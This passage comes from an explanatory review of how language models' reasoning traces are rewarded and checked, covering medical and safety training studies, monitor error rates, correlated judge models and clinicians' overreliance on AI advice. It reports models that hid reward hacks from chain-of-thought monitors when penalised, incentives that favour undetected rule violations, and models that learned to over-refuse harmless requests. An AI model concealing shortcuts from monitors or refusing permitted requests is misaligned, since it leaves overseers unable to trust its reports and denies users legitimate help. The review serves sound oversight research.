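*FaithMed* (July 2026) applies the same idea to the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. The researchers worked with clinicians on 26 initial criteria and reduced them to 15 by merging or removing those that overlapped or did little to distinguish between traces. A judge model scores each step only on the criteria that fit it, so a search does not lose credit for a flaw in the final decision. The method calculates separate advantages for the answer and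 the steps, and gives the steps a weight of 0.05.

The table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests. All versions could search for evidence.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer, plus one reasoning score for the whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Answer, plus a reasoning score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

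This comparison isolates the reasoning reward better than DAGVul's does, and the reward clearly helped when the judge scored individual steps. However, more than half of the larger model's gain over the answer-only reward came from medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. When the models had first imitated successful traces from DeepSeek-R1, the step reward added only 1.1 and 2.1 points, so models may learn much of the same behaviour from good examples.

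The traces also met more of the criteria. The larger model's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23% to 41%. These scores are weaker evidence than the answers, because training rewarded the model for meeting the same criteria. The researchers acknowledge that a model may learn to meet the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

Another limit is that rewarding a model for following retrieved evidence cannot correct evidence that is out of date. In one of the researchers' showcase examples, a 12-year-old has leprosy and four skin patches. The trained model cites a retrieved passage that recommends two drugs for patients with few patches, and rejects the option that adds clofazimine. The researchers present this as a good application of evidence, but the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms of leprosy since 2018.

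### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o graded each response on four points, all with equal weight:

- The trace assesses whether the request is safe.
- Neither the trace nor the answer contains harmful material.
- The safety analysis in the trace agrees with the answer.
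- The answer offers safe, useful advice.

The researchers then removed one reward at a time from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first results column shows how well the model handled harmful requests, and the second shows a combined score for safe answers and sound safety reasoning.

| Rewards used | Harmful requests | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.57 | 78.01 |
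| Without agreement | 92.76 | 47.85 |
| Without safety assessment | 93.72 | 52.13 |
| Without the ban on harmful material | 78.17 | 46.07 |

Removing the agreement reward lowered the combined score by 30 points but the score on harmful requests by only 7. Testing only the answers would therefore have missed most of its effect. The other rewards affect the combined score about as much, so agreement is one of several things that produce sound reasoning here.

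The result may not carry over to diagnosis or code review. The right response to a harmful request is nearly always to refuse, so when the trace recognises the harm and the answer agrees with it, both are usually correct. But in a medical case, the trace and the answer can agree on the wrong disease.

Even in this study, the model could earn the rewards by calling a harmless request harmful and then refusing it, which is consistent but wrong. A version trained without harmless requests refused 48% of them in tests, compared with 5% for the original model. Adding harmless requests to the training lowered the rate to 22%. A model trained to find vulnerabilities would also need plenty of safe code in its training, or it could learn to write consistent false alarms.

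### Penalising what a trace admits

The rewards described so far encourage things that developers want to see in a trace. Penalising things they do not want to see carries a different risk, because the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, such as code written only to pass the tests. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

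- Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often words related to hacking appeared.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure is based on words, not cases. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number taken without mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A reviewer who caught every mention would have caught 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. The same reviewer would have thought the model was improving if they had judged by vocabulary alone.

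In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one pair of runs. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI researchers had described the same problem in 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*. They used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of stronger models during coding tasks, which caught far more reward hacking than looking only at the models' actions and output. They then made the monitor part of the reward. The models became more capable and better behaved with light training, but learned to hide their intentions with heavier training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concludes that developers should never train on the method they use to detect misbehaviour.

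Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* lists penalties for long traces among the things that may make reasoning less informative. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a new model could inherit obscured reasoning by learning from an affected model's traces. Developers who train a model to imitate filtered traces from another model should therefore find out how that other model was trained.

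Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not remove the problem entirely. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a model that earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays if

extra reward > chance of detection × penalty

If a violation adds 0.5 to the reward, the penalty is 2 and the monitor catches one violation in five, the expected penalty is 0.4. This is less than the gain, so training favours the violation. Baum argues that similar incentives can favour motivated reasoning, meaning arguments made to justify a choice, even when nobody scores the reasoning. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the research organisation Apollo considers messy reasoning traces a better sign than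 polished ones, because training pressure may have produced the polish.

### Whether the same harm follows from rewarding valid steps

The evidence from Google and OpenAI is about penalising models for what their traces reveal. DAGVul and *FaithMed* mostly reward other things, such as matching a known cause or using evidence properly. How far the danger extends to these rewards depends on how a model could earn them without analysing the case any better.

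| What the reward depends on | How a model could earn it without a better analysis |
|---|---|
| The trace admits no shortcut | Take the shortcut and leave it out |
| The reasoning agrees with the answer | Choose an answer first and write reasoning to fit |
| The argument has a complete structure | Connect irrelevant steps to the verdict |
| Every written claim matches the source | Make fewer claims, or only safe ones |
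| The trace contains a list of required facts that match the source | Copy the facts without using them |

If a program compares the weight in the trace with the weight in the chart, a model that wrote 66 kg can't pass by hiding anything. It has to write the chart's figure of 60 kg, which is what the clinician wants. As with structured records, the model can still leave out kidney disease unless the check requires the trace to include it.

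Rewarding a model when its answer agrees with its reasoning is riskier because this check uses no outside source. A model that answers 400 mg after a calculation ending at 300 mg may learn to make the two match. If it does so by changing the calculation to reach 400 mg, the answer is still wrong, and a reviewer can no longer see the mismatch that would have exposed the error.

Google's result therefore isn't evidence that rewarding valid steps makes models conceal things. The three training studies don't rule this out, because their main results don't test whether the models became less likely to mention what influenced them. Researchers could test this by planting the same hints before and after training. Until they do, the safest rewards are probably those where a program compares a required fact with its source. Style can more easily raise a judge model's score, and penalizing admissions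 is the worst choice if anyone later relies on the traces to detect misconduct.

### Keeping one check out of training

Developers can detect some of these problems by keeping one check out of training and using it only for evaluation. Suppose they reward traces that a judge model accepts, and have experts read a sample of traces before and after training. If the judge's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90% but the experts' rate rises only from 60% to 61%, the model has mostly learned to produce traces that pass the judge, not traces with better reasoning.

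The reserved check should be prone to different errors than the one used in training. If training used a judge model, for example, developers could run the code to test vulnerability reports and ask clinicians to review medical reasoning.

*FaithMed* used three tests that had supplied none of its training questions. Compared with the answer-only reward, the step reward raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.8 and 6.2 points on two of the tests and lowered it by 2.6 points on the third. These results are better evidence of improvement than the higher scores on the training criteria, and they suggest that the improvement is real but uneven.

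A reserved check gradually loses its value if developers use it to make decisions. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one that scores best on the check, they are also selecting for the ability to pass it, though less strongly than if they had trained on it. They can limit this by choosing a version with one reserved check and then evaluating it with another that they use only once.

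## Measuring the checks and deciding what to do with a flag

Developers can use a check kept out of training to tell whether a model has improved, but only if they know how often the check is wrong. To measure this, they need analyses with known errors, and good models produce few of them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) wanted to see how security analysts respond when Microsoft's agent misjudges a suspicious email. The agent judged all 93 test emails correctly, so he had to make up wrong verdicts.

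Suppose 1% of reports are flawed. Experts who read 1,000 reports will find about ten flawed ones. If a check catches eight of those, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### Seeded and natural errors

Deliberately inserting errors, or seeding, gives testers as many errors as they want, with exact labels. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) put one error into each of 42 reasoning traces, so they knew which step a reader should find. But testers usually start from correct traces. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved in all six formats under study. A test built this way leaves out the hard problems, where natural errors are most likely. It also favors a verifier trained on errors made by the same method, like the one in MedPRMBench.

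Seeded errors can be hard to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one inserted error, and the best reviewer mentioned 27% of the errors. Some of the errors missing from its finished review appeared in its working notes.

A tester should also record which error a check reports, because a judge can correctly reject a document for some other defect without noticing the seeded fault. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a judge model with a calculator found slightly more seeded faults than one without (318 against 307) but gave fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415).

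Experts have to label natural errors, which is expensive, and they often disagree. For instance, the four kidney specialists who graded clinical reasoning agreed only weakly. A reasonable plan is to use seeded errors to compare recall across error types, and to have experts read a random sample of unaltered reports. The sample has to include reports that passed, because reading only flagged reports would not reveal what the check missed.

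Comparing flags with final answers takes less work but can mislead. When two errors cancel out, as in the earlier dosing example, a good check will flag the trace, but this comparison would count the flag as a false alarm.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 reports

Suppose that the check in the earlier hospital example keeps its recall of 80% but has a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 10%. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the share of reports that are flawed, the precision for flagged reports is

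precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

The table applies this to two sets of 1,000 reports.

| | 100 flawed | 10 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Sound reports flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| All flags | 125 | 57.5 |
| Precision for flagged reports | 64% | 14% |
| Flawed reports that pass | 20 | 2 |

The check may still be useful despite its 14% precision. If a report takes ten minutes to review, a person can read the 58 flagged reports in under ten hours and find eight of the ten flawed ones. Reading all 1,000 would take about 167 hours. The same precision would be unacceptable if each flag automatically blocked a treatment.

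For half the flags to be right when 1% of reports are flawed, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Most checks can trade recall for fewer false alarms by flagging only the reports with the highest scores. How much recall they lose depends on how well the scores separate flawed reports from sound ones.

### Reasoning and strict limits on false alarms

A judge model that reasons before it decides is usually more accurate, but it can do worse under a strict limit on false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning's Razor* on safety filters and on models that check whether a source supports an answer (a grounding check). They ran each model with and without written reasoning and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts.

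Reasoning raised the accuracy of a specially trained safety filter from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when the researchers limited false positives to 1%, reasoning lowered its recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. If 10 of 1,000 items were harmful, the filter would raise about ten false alarms either way, but it would catch about four of the harmful items without reasoning and only one or two with it.

When false alarms score as high as real finds, a stricter threshold removes both. The cause of these high-scoring false alarms seems to be overconfidence. In one example, a user made a harmless request for a short video script about making money with AI tools. The model's probability that the request was unsafe was 9% at the start of its reasoning, then rose to 99% after it wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams.

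Reasoning did help on some data. On questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, because the model already made few false alarms there. Averaging the scores from both modes worked best overall. Across six sets of source-checking questions, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at the limit to 58.0%, from 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it, and kept the higher accuracy.

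Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 was a poor substitute for using its verdict probabilities. On the safety tests, QwQ-32B's recall without reasoning fell from 30.6% to 10.0%, and on several datasets it was zero. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models use too few distinct numbers for a precise threshold. This matters to customers whose provider does not disclose probabilities. The models in the study are now old, so customers should measure recall at their own limit rather than assume the same loss.

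### Two checks with the same blind spots

A second check can catch what the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. For two checks that each miss a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

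*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among judge models that picked the better of two responses. The table combines the paper's figures with a miss rate of 20%. The judges were not looking for flawed reasoning, so the middle column is only an illustration.

| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss | Judges with this correlation |
|---|---|---|
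| 0 | 4.0% | None (independent checks) |
| 0.07 | 5.1% | A leading commercial model and a small open one |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | Ten judges built from five small open models |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 |
| 1 | 20.0% | None (identical blind spots) |

The three commercial judges were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers did not help much, because the correlation between commercial models from different companies (0.42) was about the same as between Google's own models (0.40).

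The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n is n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ). By this measure, the ten small judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding five small models to six commercial ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Such a mixture also gave the most accurate majority votes on one of the two datasets. On the other, the three commercial models alone did better, at 93.3% against 91.5%, although Hossain and colleagues write that the mixture was the most accurate.

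Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even smaller effective number of votes with nine older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

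Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also lists disagreement among human raters as a possible reason two different kinds of judge made the same errors. When the correct label is in doubt, models that share a reasonable minority view all count as wrong.

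The rule for combining checks also affects both false positives and missed errors. If a report is flagged when either check flags it, two independent checks with false-positive rates of 5% each wrongly flag 9.75% of sound reports. If both checks must flag it, the rate falls to 0.25%, but the pair misses 36% of errors.

Letting a model dismiss another system's alarms follows the second rule. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed security alerts and closed about 90% of the false ones. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see part of a real attack. The share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to 30–37%.

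### Four responses to a flag

When a check flags an analysis, the system can have the model revise it, start again with a new sample, give no answer, or pass the case to a person.

| Response | Most useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | The check names the faulty step and the source settles the question | The model rewords the error or adds a new one |
| Resample | The model's errors vary between runs | Every run contains the same error |
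| Abstain | Someone can handle the case in another way | Sound work goes unused, and a delay may do harm |
| Send to a person | The case needs judgement or outside knowledge | The person accepts a persuasive error |

Revision works better when the reviewer starts fresh and goes back to the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied models that investigate security alerts. Missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence, and a review within the same conversation could add new errors. The paper's system states an explicit claim, then reviews it in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. This cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. Because the system changes several things at once, the result does not show how much the separate review contributed.

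### Robot plans with an exact check

Robot planning shows what these responses can achieve when the check is almost perfect. In *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model planned tasks such as stacking blocks. The rules, starting position and goal were written in a formal language, so a program could determine exactly whether a plan worked.

The system checks plans while the model is still reasoning:

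1. It pauses when the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction.
2. On a separate copy of the conversation, it asks the model to write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far.
3. A program tests the plan. If it is valid, the system stops and returns it. If it is safe but unfinished, the model continues. If it breaks a rule, the model receives the faulty action and the reason.
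4. If the same violation appears at three checkpoints in a row, the system tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

The table shows the share of 500 tasks that models of three sizes solved.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| Check the finished plan, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
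| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Checking both during the reasoning and after the plan was finished worked best at every model size, though checking only during the reasoning was not clearly better than checking only the finished plan. Stopping early helps because models sometimes discard a good plan. On one type of task, the largest model failed 32 times without feedback, and it had already produced a valid plan in 27 of those cases. The models were also poor at detecting their own mistakes and revised fewer than 37% of unsafe plans by the next checkpoint.

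Feedback did not always work, and a model might keep trying to move a block that still had another on top of it. A conventional planning program solved all 500 tasks, so the results matter mainly as a test of the method.

Writing out the plan implied by the reasoning is the least reliable stage. The written plan matched a human reading of the reasoning at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. An error at this stage can trigger the wrong feedback, but it cannot let an invalid plan through, because the system returns the same plan that the program tested. Xu and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the rules as written. A valid plan can still be dangerous if the specification omits a hazard or the camera misreads the scene.

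### Revising until the check passes

When a check is imperfect, every new attempt gives a flawed analysis another chance to pass. The number of attempts does not matter with an exact check, because an invalid plan never passes it.

The check with 80% recall misses 20% of flawed reports. If each revision rewords a flawed report without repairing it, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. This is 20% for one version, 49% for three and 67% for five.

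If 100 of 1,000 reports are flawed, 875 pass on the first attempt, and 20 of those (2.3%) are flawed. With up to five attempts, nearly all 900 sound reports pass, but so do 67 flawed ones, so 7% of passed reports are flawed. The extra attempts raise the pass rate from 87.5% to about 97% without improving any report.

Real revisions could do better or worse than this example suggests. They repair some errors, but the feedback also tells the model what the check flagged, and the model may remove only that. VeriCoT's results on logic puzzles are consistent with this concern: traces that passed only after revision had correct answers less often than those that passed the first time. Drawing new samples until one passes can also produce a trace that passes the check but is still wrong.

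A system should therefore limit the number of attempts. It can also test the final version with a different check that gave no feedback during the revisions.

### Whether people catch the errors

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can spot what is wrong. Bono's trial gives some of the best evidence from security. Each analyst sorted 25 emails. A group of 52 worked alone, while a group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its reasons.

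When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, versus 17% for analysts working alone. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made mistakes at about the same rate (54% and 48%). The analysts therefore examined the agent's alarms critically but were less careful when it called an email harmless. A pass from a reasoning check also tells analysts that no problem was found, so it could have the same effect.

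Bono concludes that analysts need not look at emails the agent has cleared, which saves a lot of time. However, analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear malicious emails still caught just over half of them, and nobody would catch those if analysts skipped cleared emails.

Written reasoning can improve doctors' decisions without helping them find errors in that reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

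The researchers attribute this to doctors using the reasoning to recognise wrong advice, but their data only partly support that explanation. Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with hardly any explanation. When the advice was a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps. In cases where the format did not affect whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

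The doctors also did not seem to penalise bad reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through step-by-step reasoning, they accepted the diagnosis 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if the explanation was wrong.

Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's.

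*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers. Both results could hold if sources help readers when they expose a mismatch with the answer, but mislead them when they seem to confirm an error. A grounding check could then be most useful for citations that look convincing but do not support the claim.

Neither training nor experience fully protects reviewers. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received ChatGPT suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted, while the other received error-free suggestions. According to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the flawed advice lowered accuracy by 14 points, though part of that gap may come from the comparison group benefiting from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*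 cites an earlier mammogram study in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

The layout of the reasoning also matters, and people do not always prefer the layout that helps them most. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, 50 participants looked for errors planted in traces of about four steps each.

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the faulty step | Flagged a correct trace |
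|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Each participant judged each format only once, and the tasks were school-level arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. Even so, the result gives designers of structured records a reason to test fields separately with programs and with people, since fields that help a program check an analysis may not help a person.

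Explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone, according to research that Liu and Gao summarise. A flag that reads "the trace has 66 kg, line 4 of the chart has 60 kg" meets that condition, while a long critique may only give the reviewer a second argument to evaluate. A small study in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) is consistent with this. Its 24 participants judged 78% of security alerts correctly when they could see what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 71% when they read a short written rationale. Novices in particular tended to accept the rationales uncritically.

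Liu and Gao also cite evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A hospital could apply this to flagged cases by asking the clinician for a dose before showing the model's answer and the flag. It could do the same with a random sample of passed cases, and occasionally include cases with known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.
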